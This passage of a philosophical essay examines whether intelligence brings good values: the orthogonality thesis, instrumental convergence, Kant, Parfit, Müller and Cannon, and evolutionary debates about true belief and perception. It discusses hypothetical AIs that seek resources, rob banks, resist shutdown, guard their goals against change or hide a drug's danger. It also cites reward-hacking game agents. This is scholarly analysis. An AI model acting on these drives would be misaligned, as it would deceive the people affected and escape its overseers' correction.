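| High-risk patients only | 200 | 150 | 180 | $1 million |
| Everyone | 290 | −210 | 90 | $10 million |

If the side effect is real, giving the drug to everyone prevents 290 deaths and causes 500, for a net loss of 210 lives. The first system therefore offers the drug only to high-risk patients, and the second sells it to everyone. Each maximises its own expected utility. More evidence or better arithmetic wouldn't lead them to the same decision, because they already agree on the facts.

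Their beliefs may soon diverge, though, because an agent's goals affect which facts it tries to find out. Suppose a trial could establish before the launch whether the side effect exists. The first system would sell to everyone if the drug turned out to be safe and only to high-risk patients if it didn't, so it would expect to save 0.6 × 290 + 0.4 × 150 = 234 lives, 54 more than without the trial. The second system would sell to everyone whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the trial, and it has a reason not to if a bad result might leak.

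Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a court would fine the company $30 million for selling a deadly drug to people who didn't need it. The second system's expected return from selling to everyone falls to $10 million − 0.4 × $30 million, a loss of $2 million, so it now also sells only to high-risk patients. It also chooses the trial, which would raise its expected return from $1 million to $6.4 million. Someone who saw only the two systems' behaviour couldn't tell which of them had the patients' welfare as a goal.

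### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else, which would make it an *instrumental goal*. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips in the future.

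Bostrom thinks such goals sound absurd partly because the only intelligent minds people know are human ones, which are all very similar. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of these.

Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or work so differently from a person that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

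Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published a longer defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, in 2013. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is reasonably simple and doesn't refer to their own intelligence.

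Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer specifies, so in theory any measurable goal can be combined with the highest intelligence. To extend this to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a physically possible machine that would pursue its goal as well as possible. If it succeeded, such a machine could exist, whoever built it. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

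He also argues that engineers who can build a human-level AI could probably give it a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. Human goals vary widely, even among great scientists, who have included humanitarians such as Darwin but also Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. However, Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Neither group of scientists is a representative sample, and scientists differ from other people in much besides intelligence. Ishii's case shows that brilliance doesn't guarantee decency, but Aaronson could still be right that the two tend to go together in people.

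Armstrong's argument is strongest as a defence of what is possible. But it has a gap for anyone who thinks real intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals. AIXI can't question its goals because its reward is fixed, so a critic can deny that it is the most intelligent agent imaginable.

### Different goals, similar means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even if goals can vary widely, some of an unfamiliar machine's behaviour would be predictable, because certain steps help with almost any goal. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless engineers deliberately counteracted them. He listed drives to improve oneself, avoid harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and protect one's goals from change.

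His standard example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Both drug-selling systems would likewise have reasons to gather money and stop anyone from switching them off, although only one wants to save lives.

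Bostrom calls this idea *instrumental convergence*. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Most people file a tax return, whatever they want from life, because not filing would cause them trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one.

Goals also tend to be stable, for a similar reason. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if its goal changes, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Bostrom lists exceptions. For example, an agent might make itself value keeping promises, and let others verify the change, so that they will trade with it.

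Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives another exception. A stronger machine captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because doing so leads to the most paperclips.

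Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies. The chess robot has a reason to rob a bank, but it also has reasons not to, such as the risk that someone will catch it and switch it off. Which reasons are stronger depends on how powerful the robot is and what other goals it has.

### Kant and Korsgaard

Kant held that anyone who acts for a reason acts on some general principle, and that reason itself can test the principle. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle she does. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them and the man's plan would fail, so he is relying on other people's honesty while making an exception for himself.

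The sales-maximising system fails the same test if it hides the danger of its drug. Its plan works only because patients generally trust sellers to warn them, and they would lose that trust if every seller hid such dangers. For Kant this is a failure of reason, although the system breaks no rule of probability or expected utility.

A follower of Hume can accept all this and still ask why the system should change its plan, since an agent can understand Kant's test without wanting to pass it. Most other sellers are in fact honest, so the plan will succeed. Expected utility depends on what is likely to happen, while Kant's test concerns what would happen if everyone followed the same principle.

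In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), perhaps the best modern defence of Kant's approach, Christine Korsgaard tries to show why a rational agent should care about other people. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. To answer, they need some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a friend. Korsgaard argues that each of these identities matters to a person only because she is a human being who needs reasons to live by. Anyone who values anything must therefore value her own humanity. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are by nature shareable, so a person who values humanity in herself has to value it in others.

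The last step is the hardest to defend. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who consistently aims to maximise suffering. Such a person might value his own ability to choose and nobody else's. Korsgaard has to show that his thinking is contradictory, and many philosophers don't believe it is.

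In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers applied the dispute to a series of AI systems in which each designs a more intelligent successor. If Hume is right, greater intelligence won't improve their values, so much depends on the values the first designers choose. If Kant is right and intelligence goes together with rationality, later systems might reject their inherited values as irrational. People would then have less control over the machines' values, but the machines might be better than people morally as well as intellectually. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He also pointed out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality, which an intelligent machine could lack.

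According to a 2015 essay on the Oxford University Press blog, even if Kant's argument works, it applies only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely good at changing its surroundings to suit its desires without being such an agent.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit tried to show that some goals are irrational in themselves, even when the person who holds them has the facts right. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and when Tuesday arrives he minds it as anyone would.

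Most people find this preference crazy. If they are right, reason does more than find means to ends, and caring only about paperclips might be irrational too. Bostrom replies that he doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational, because by intelligence he means only skill at prediction and planning. The man could still be excellent at both, and a machine that was would be just as powerful whether or not it counted as rational.

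Petersen doubts that the man could plan so well. He borrows a more detailed version of the case from the philosopher Sharon Street, whose character Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and try to escape it. Her goals change twice a week, although by Bostrom's own account intelligent agents have a reason to keep their goals stable.

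This is a good objection to the Tuesday case, but it doesn't cover every strange goal. The paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so its desires never conflict. Street's example comes from her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks people who imagine such characters in full detail are less tempted to accuse them of missing some truth about what matters.

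### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen's main argument starts from the practical difficulty that engineers can't write down a complicated goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" is more complicated than it looks. Someone has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or would snap at a touch, and whether something is still a paperclip when no paper is left to clip. A machine with any complex goal will therefore have to learn what the goal is, and Petersen argues that learning a goal involves reasoning about it.

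Hume's followers reply that a machine needs a standard for comparing goals to learn that one is better than another, and that this standard was its real goal all along. Without a standard, they argue, a change of goal is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen (2020) takes this problem seriously in *Machines learning values*, listing it among three philosophical problems for anyone who wants machines to learn human values.

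Petersen answers that people do seem to reason about which goals to have. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, he seems to have found a better goal. Even if he always wanted happiness and only discovered a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is much the same as choosing a goal. Petersen suggests that people judge goals by *coherence*, meaning how well all their beliefs and aims fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too abstract to be a goal itself.

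He finds a similar two-way influence between beliefs and goals in one of Bostrom's own proposals, in which a machine assigns a probability to each possible version of its goal and acts on the average. If it assigns a 30% chance to staples counting as paperclips, it values a staple at 0.3 of a paperclip. It then has a reason to find out whether they count before it turns the world's steel into staples.

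Petersen concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. He accepts that coherence alone may not be enough to make an agent ethical, because of Gibbard's example of Caligula, a coherent agent who wants others to suffer. He therefore adds that any superintelligence will have further beliefs that lead a coherent reasoner to behave ethically. Part of his reasoning is that a settled plan depends on cooperation from one's future selves, and that a future self with completely different goals is arguably another agent.

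This still falls far short of ethics. A machine whose future selves all have the goal of making paperclips can cooperate with them perfectly and still ignore everyone else. Engineers also have to specify what the machine is trying to learn, and if that is what its owners mean by "sales", careful reasoning will make it better at selling things. The argument also doesn't apply to simple goals that engineers can program directly, such as calculating more digits of pi.

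### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, don't object to the orthogonality thesis as such. They object to how it is used in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they set out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
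3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think each premise is true on some reading, but that the two need different meanings of "intelligence", so the conclusion doesn't follow. A machine that escapes human control needs *general* intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities at a much higher level. People can reflect on their goals, so a machine with general intelligence could too. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

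One could try using only instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon reply that programs with superhuman skill at Go already exist and threaten nobody, since they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and recognize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this widely would never notice that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they see no principled reason to allow it the first kind of thought but not the second.

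Häggström replies that the line isn't arbitrary. The machine can consider any thought a person can, including the thought that it should stop playing. But its present goal is the only standard it has for judging whether a different goal would be better. By that standard, giving up Go usually looks bad, while thoughts about electricity and bribes are useful because they help it win.

He adds that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing people is bad is false when killing them makes no difference to the number of wins, and a superintelligent player would reject it. If "bad" means something else, such as causing more suffering than pleasure, the player can agree that killing people is bad and carry on.

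Müller and Cannon can still point out that people reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung answers that people's most basic goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. Alternatively, people and machines may differ, because training can set a machine's goals separately from its ability to reason. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI with a general understanding of the world, including itself, may well change its final goal as it develops.

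Häggström's reply works for an agent with one clear final goal that it uses to judge everything. It is less convincing for an agent that, like a person, has many vague and conflicting aims, because it can use some of them to revise the others. But the revised aims would not necessarily be good. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their arguments suggest.

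### Would knowing what is right be enough?

The remaining hope is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and then do it. Häggström identifies three conditions for this. There must be moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants (*moral realism*), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and anyone who knows them must be motivated to follow them (*moral internalism*). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but thinks it deserves a probability above zero. That possibility would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling one out.

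Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Even that minority view may not help. An *amoralist* can teach moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because he isn't motivated to act on it. Dung applies this to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its statement wasn't a sincere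 moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither, and other desires could outweigh any moral motivation it had.

A machine that followed the moral truth might not be good for people, either. Bostrom considered the case where morality required maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be the best design. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

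### From possible to likely

These arguments do little to establish how likely a machine with bad goals is. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the modest claim that such a machine is possible in theory, then substitute a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong is careful to say that real designers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and that the orthogonality thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good ones.

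Some philosophers think that intelligence and ethics might develop together by default. Dung describes Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Railton draws partly on research into psychopaths, who have problems with both. If he is right, a machine that lacked moral sensitivity might also be worse at solving other problems. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a highly intelligent machine without good values could be unlikely but still possible. But Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns moral abilities, which can serve other goals. The sales-maximising drug seller could use an excellent understanding of what patients care about to write better advertisements.

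Dung finds more relevant evidence in how engineers train machines. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose the reward separately from the system that learns to earn it, and they have trained systems to excel at earning many different rewards. Some of these systems learned to collect points in a video game by circling forever instead of playing as the designers intended. In these cases, at least, greater skill didn't lead to a more sensible goal.

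Video games are much simpler than the real world, though, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to handle many complex real-world tasks using any reward they chose, or whether such training would restrict the goals that result. It is also unclear what counts as the final goal of a system trained in other ways, such as an LLM in pretraining.

### What evolution implies about moral knowledge

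If natural selection shaped human minds for reproduction, it presumably shaped human values too. Some philosophers conclude that people can't trust their values to track moral truth, while others think reason can correct the values that selection distorted.

Street made the first argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People everywhere tend to think they should protect their children, return favours and stay alive. Natural selection would favour these attitudes because they help people leave descendants. Moral realists therefore have to explain how selection's influence on our attitudes relates to the moral truths they believe in.

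If the evolutionary pressures that shaped people's values had no relation to independent moral truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those values to be right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. A realist might reply that there is a relation, because our ancestors survived partly by recognising moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not any independent truth made the feeling correct. By contrast, it is hard to explain why seeing cliffs helped anyone survive without mentioning real cliffs. Street concludes that nothing is valuable independently of the attitudes of creatures who value things.

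Realists have an answer, which David Enoch developed in 2010. Selection pushed people towards believing that survival is good. If survival is generally good, their beliefs roughly match the truth, and the match is no coincidence, even though selection didn't favour those beliefs for being true. Street's supporters object that Enoch assumes a moral claim when the reliability of moral claims is in question. Enoch's supporters can reply that defending the reliability of eyesight also requires trusting some things that people have seen.

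In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution casts doubt on many moral beliefs, including the belief that people should put themselves and their families first. But they think one principle isn't open to this doubt. It comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and it requires each person to give the good of any other individual as much weight as her own. Natural selection wouldn't favour this, because someone who did as much for distant strangers as for her own children would probably leave fewer descendants. Yet careful thinkers in different traditions have arrived at similar ideas. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute this to reason, arguing that selection favoured the ability to reason because it was useful in other ways, and that people can also use it to grasp moral truths,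 much as they use it for advanced mathematics that never helped anyone survive.

However, a belief isn't true just because it lacks an evolutionary explanation, and culture might explain this one. People who praise impartiality may gain a reputation for fairness, and large societies work better when strangers can trust each other. Praising the principle also requires much less sacrifice than living by it, so selection may not have worked strongly against those who accept it.

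Guy Kahane raised a more serious problem in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The principle requires people to promote everyone's good equally, but it doesn't define what is good. The obvious starting point is that suffering is bad, and natural selection readily explains that belief, since animals that didn't mind injury died young. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's family, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. And if people can defend that belief despite its origin, they may be able to defend favouring their families in the same way.

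The evolutionary premise therefore gives mixed support to the hope that machines will have better values. A machine has no children to favour, so on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view it might accept impartial benevolence more easily than people do. But selection also gave people their concern about suffering, and a machine without that concern could treat everyone equally by caring about nobody. If Street is right, there is no independent moral truth for a machine to find, and its values will depend on its designers and its training. An LLM trained on human writing learns a great deal about human values, including people's favouritism as well as their compassion.

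## Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Street applies her argument only to beliefs about value. Other philosophers think evolution casts doubt on everything people believe. If they are right, the case for more rational machines has a strong starting point. But the case also undermines itself, because the people making it reason with evolved brains.

### Quine, Stich and Plantinga

The American philosopher W. V. Quine was optimistic that natural selection favours true beliefs. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he wrote that creatures that keep drawing the wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before they reproduce. A bird that gets sick from one striped caterpillar and then avoids all striped caterpillars will usually outlive a bird that avoids only the branch where it found the first one. If chicks inherit their parents' way of generalising, the better way will spread.

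Stephen Stich challenged this view in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). An animal with many foods to choose from loses little by avoiding a safe plant, but it may die if it eats a poisonous one. A habit of believing that unfamiliar plants are poisonous could therefore keep it alive even if most of those beliefs were false. Stich also questioned whether natural selection is the main force in evolution.

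Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, goes much further. He argues against *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything else supernatural. If naturalism is true and people evolved, he says, their minds are probably unreliable, because natural selection favours useful behaviour whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution then has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two. Plantinga objects to the combination because he thinks a God who guided evolution could have given people reliable minds.

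In one of his examples, a prehistoric man called Paul meets a tiger. Paul thinks it is a friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he also believes that the best way to pet it is to run away. He therefore survives even though both beliefs are false.

This kind of luck is hard to repeat. If Paul thinks running away from things brings him closer to them, he will also run away from food. If he believes it only about tigers, he will need separate lucky mistakes for snakes and cliffs. A man who knows that tigers are dangerous and that running takes him away from danger can use the same knowledge when he meets a lion.

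Plantinga points out that bacteria survive without beliefs, and that an animal can escape predators with simple sensors connected to its muscles. Boudry and Vlerick (2014) reply in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* that most organisms also live without wings, but a bird still needs wings that work. Likewise, once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, those beliefs have to be roughly true in situations that matter for its survival.

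Plantinga also argues that a belief moves the body through its physical properties in the brain, so it would have the same effect even if its content were different. Boudry and Vlerick compare this to swapping the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys. The key now labelled 4 still enters a 3, because what a key stands for depends on what it does. Similarly, if a brain state regularly makes a thirsty person walk five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water five miles south. She would take the same walk if the belief were false, but she would find nothing to drink.

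Boudry and Vlerick also object that Plantinga asks only whether human minds are reliable. A mind can be reliable about some subjects, such as where to find water, and unreliable about others, such as the origin of species. Their reply therefore works best for beliefs that guide action and have consequences when wrong.

### Caution doesn't require false beliefs

Stich's poison example illustrates what the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss later called *error management theory*. When one kind of mistake regularly does more harm than another, natural selection can favour a bias towards the less harmful one, even if this leads to more mistakes overall.

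Suppose an animal hears a rustle and puts the probability of a predator at p. If it flees needlessly, it loses F, the cost of the energy and feeding time. If it stays when there is a predator, it loses M, which is much larger. Its expected loss is (1 − p) × F if it flees and p × M if it stays. It should therefore flee when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the loss from fleeing needlessly, F, is 1 and the loss from staying when a predator is there, M, is 99. The animal should then flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1%. At a probability of 5%, staying has an expected loss of 4.95, while fleeing has an expected loss of only 0.95. About 95 of every 100 flights at this probability will be needless, but they don't require the animal to misjudge the probability or to believe that a predator is there.

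A false belief could produce the same behaviour. An animal might flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not. To flee at the right times, it would have to exaggerate the odds 99-fold, so that odds of 1 to 99 became even. It would then judge a 5% chance to be about 84%.

This exaggeration would distort other decisions. Suppose the animal must also decide whether to abandon its burrow, and that moving needlessly and staying near a predator each carry a loss of 50. At a true probability of 5%, moving has an expected loss of 47.5 and staying only 2.5, but an animal that thought the probability was 84% would move. An animal with an accurate probability could make both decisions well, fleeing from the rustle but keeping its burrow.

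McKay and Dennett make the same point in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) about people crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are almost certain that no car is coming. This means only that they believe there might be a car, not that they believe there is one.

False beliefs are therefore difficult to infer from cautious behaviour. Haselton and her colleagues have found that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, while women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit. McKay and Dennett reply that such results may reflect rules about when to act rather than false beliefs. Asking people for an estimate, as well as what they would do, provides better evidence, but people can also adjust the estimates they give towards the safer answer.

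The calculation shows only that caution doesn't require false beliefs. McKay and Dennett accept that exaggerated beliefs might sometimes have been easier to evolve than a separate rule for cautious action.

### Can a false belief be useful in itself?

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured for their own effects. They excluded mistakes that are merely side effects of a useful system. For example, a smoke detector that often goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves aren't useful. A detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better than either.

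They rejected one candidate after another. One was the false belief that a sugar pill is medicine, which sometimes seems to help people recover. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that the body holds back its most demanding defences until it expects help. Signs of help were usually genuine in the past, so natural selection could have favoured responding to them. On this account, the sugar pill triggers the same response.

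McKay and Dennett also considered the idea that people evolved to believe in watchful gods because the fear of punishment made them behave better. In one experiment, students were less willing to cheat after a researcher casually mentioned that someone had seen a ghost in the room. But the researchers didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts, and someone can feel uneasy about a ghost she doesn't believe in, just as people tremble on a glass floor they know is safe. McKay and Dennett also found no direct evidence for Trivers's theory of self-deception.

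Only *positive illusions* met their criteria. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs could help children survive by keeping couples together and parents devoted.

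McKay and Dennett don't claim that these beliefs are useful *because* they are false. A parent who thinks her daughter is unusually clever may take better care of her whether or not the belief is true. Natural selection would favour holding the belief even without good evidence, and in many families it would be false.

Some of their evidence comes from a late-1980s study that followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Men who scored high for realistic acceptance of their death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, symptoms, self-reported health and time since diagnosis.

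This evidence is suggestive but weak. Some men may have been healthier in ways that the researchers didn't measure, which could have made them both more hopeful and longer-lived. Living longer also doesn't necessarily mean leaving more descendants. The ratings of partners and children are weak evidence for a different reason, since people can disagree about what counts as a good sense of humour and all be right by their own standards.

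Wilson and Lynn (2010), in *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, disagree with McKay and Dennett on both points. They think useful false beliefs are common but positive illusions are a poor example. One study they cite found no link between emotional well-being and survival in patients with head and neck cancer. Wilson has also argued that religion evolved as an adaptation, which would make McKay and Dennett's list far too short.

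McKay and Dennett's exception is narrow, but it refutes the claim that natural selection always favours true beliefs. Overall, they judge that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances."

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think this is far too optimistic, at least about perception. According to their interface theory, people perceive the world much as they see files on a computer screen. A blue icon in the corner lets someone open or delete a file, but the file itself isn't blue or in the corner. Hoffman thinks even three-dimensional space and the objects in it may be part of the human interface and not of the world.

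Their main mathematical argument appears in Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They imagine animals competing for territories or food. Each animal gets a sensation from every option and has to choose one. Two strategies compete:

- *Truth* works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation. It then chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest fitness value.
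- *Fitness-only* considers every state that could have caused each sensation, weights its fitness value by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest average.

Both strategies use Bayes' rule and the same senses, and both have information about how common each state is and how much fitness it provides.

In the paper's example, there are three foods and two possible sensations, which could be a sweet smell and a sour smell:

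| Food | How common it is | Chance that it smells sweet | Chance that it smells sour | Fitness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, a sweet-smelling food is A with probability 1/13, B with probability 9/13 and C with probability 3/13. A sour-smelling food is A with probability 1/5, B with probability 1/5 and C with probability 3/5.

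Truth therefore identifies the sweet food as B and the sour food as C. It chooses the sweet one, because 4 is more than 3. Fitness-only compares the averages:

- Sweet: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5
- Sour: (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6

It chooses the sour food and does better, because food that smells sour has a one-in-five chance of being the very nutritious food A. The Truth strategy ignores this chance because A is never the most probable explanation of a smell.

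The theorem generalises the example. If there are n possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, across all possible fitness values and all possible ways for states to be common or rare, is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is about 33% for four sensations, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. Strict domination means that Fitness-only would eventually take over a very large population.

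The main step in the proof is that Fitness-only, by definition, chooses the option with the highest expected fitness, so no other choice can beat it on average. Truth can match it only by choosing the same option, and the rest of the proof estimates how often that happens. The estimate treats the two strategies' choices as unrelated, but both depend on the same fitness values. An animal whose senses nearly always identify the true state will usually make the same choice under either strategy.

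The theorem also defines truth-seeking very narrowly. Under its Truth strategy, an agent makes one best guess and ignores the chance that it is wrong. An epistemically rational agent keeps the whole range of probabilities, and if she is also instrumentally rational, she uses them to maximise expected utility. The Fitness-only strategy does exactly this, with fitness as the utility.

A Fitness-only animal also needs true information to succeed. Suppose it wrongly believed that food A didn't exist. It would calculate an average of 3.75 for the sweet smell and 3.25 for the sour one, choose the sweet food, and get an average food value of 5, nearly a quarter less than the 6.6 it could have had.

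Prakash and colleagues put both strategies in a Bayesian framework so that the two could compete on equal terms, though they reject the idea that perception estimates the state of an objective world. But the theorem compares two ways of making decisions with the same senses, so it doesn't show that evolution would favour senses that hide the world.

### What would make a perception false?

Hoffman's wider argument relies on the fact that more of a good thing isn't always better. Too little salt is dangerous, and so is too much. If perception evolved to track fitness, an animal might perceive both extremes as "bad" and the middle as "good", with no separate sense of how much salt there is.

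The vision scientist Barton Anderson objected to this in 2015, as Dalla Riva describes in a 2026 preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*. An animal that senses only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to look for salt or avoid it. It needs to perceive the amount of salt, and it can still prefer a moderate amount. A fitness peak in the middle is therefore a reason for perception to track the real quantity.

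Hoffman's side could reply that in Prakash and colleagues' model, the fitness value of something depends on the animal's current state and activity. Salt, for example, is worth a lot to an animal that lacks it and little to one that has had too much. Prakash and colleagues add that their theorem still applies when fitness values change quickly. But then the animal's perception of the same salt would have to change whenever its needs did. A stable sense of saltiness combined with changing preferences would serve the animal equally well.

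The philosopher Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, objects that nobody can call a perception false without first saying what it represents. Some dragonflies look for water by detecting horizontally polarised light, which water reflects. Shiny tombstones reflect it too, so the dragonflies sometimes lay their eggs on them. The dragonfly's perception is false if it means "there is water here", but true if it means "there is horizontally polarised light here". In the second case, the dragonfly has responded unhelpfully to a true perception.

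Cohen applies this to the computer icon as well. The words "snow is white" can be true without being white. Similarly, an icon doesn't have to resemble a file to give correct information about it. An icon that means there is a file in a certain folder is accurate if the file is there. Even a perception that tracked only payoffs could be accurate about payoffs.

Hoffman and his colleagues partly concede the point about icons. They say their theory depends on the precisely defined strategies in their evolutionary games, not on the metaphor. Cohen answers that the games have the same problem, because they too rely on assumptions about what a perception represents.

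Cohen's argument undermines Hoffman's claim to have shown that perception is false, but it doesn't show that perception is true, since that also depends on what perceptions represent. It is easier to test whether evolved perception preserves real distinctions in the world. In this sense, a *veridical representation* is one that represents different things differently, whatever they look or feel like.

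### Which distinctions are worth keeping?

More information doesn't always make a task easier. In a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues show this with a world that has four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit might represent whether a place has food, and the second whether it has a predator. An animal has to answer one of three questions: what the first digit is, what the second digit is, or whether the two digits differ.

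Some animals can't tell all four states apart. The table shows the best accuracy that each of four kinds of animal can reach if it chooses its answers separately for each question. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

| States that seem the same | Information kept | First digit | Second digit | Do the digits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01; 10 and 11 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
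| 00 and 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 00 and 01 | 1.5 bits | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| None | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

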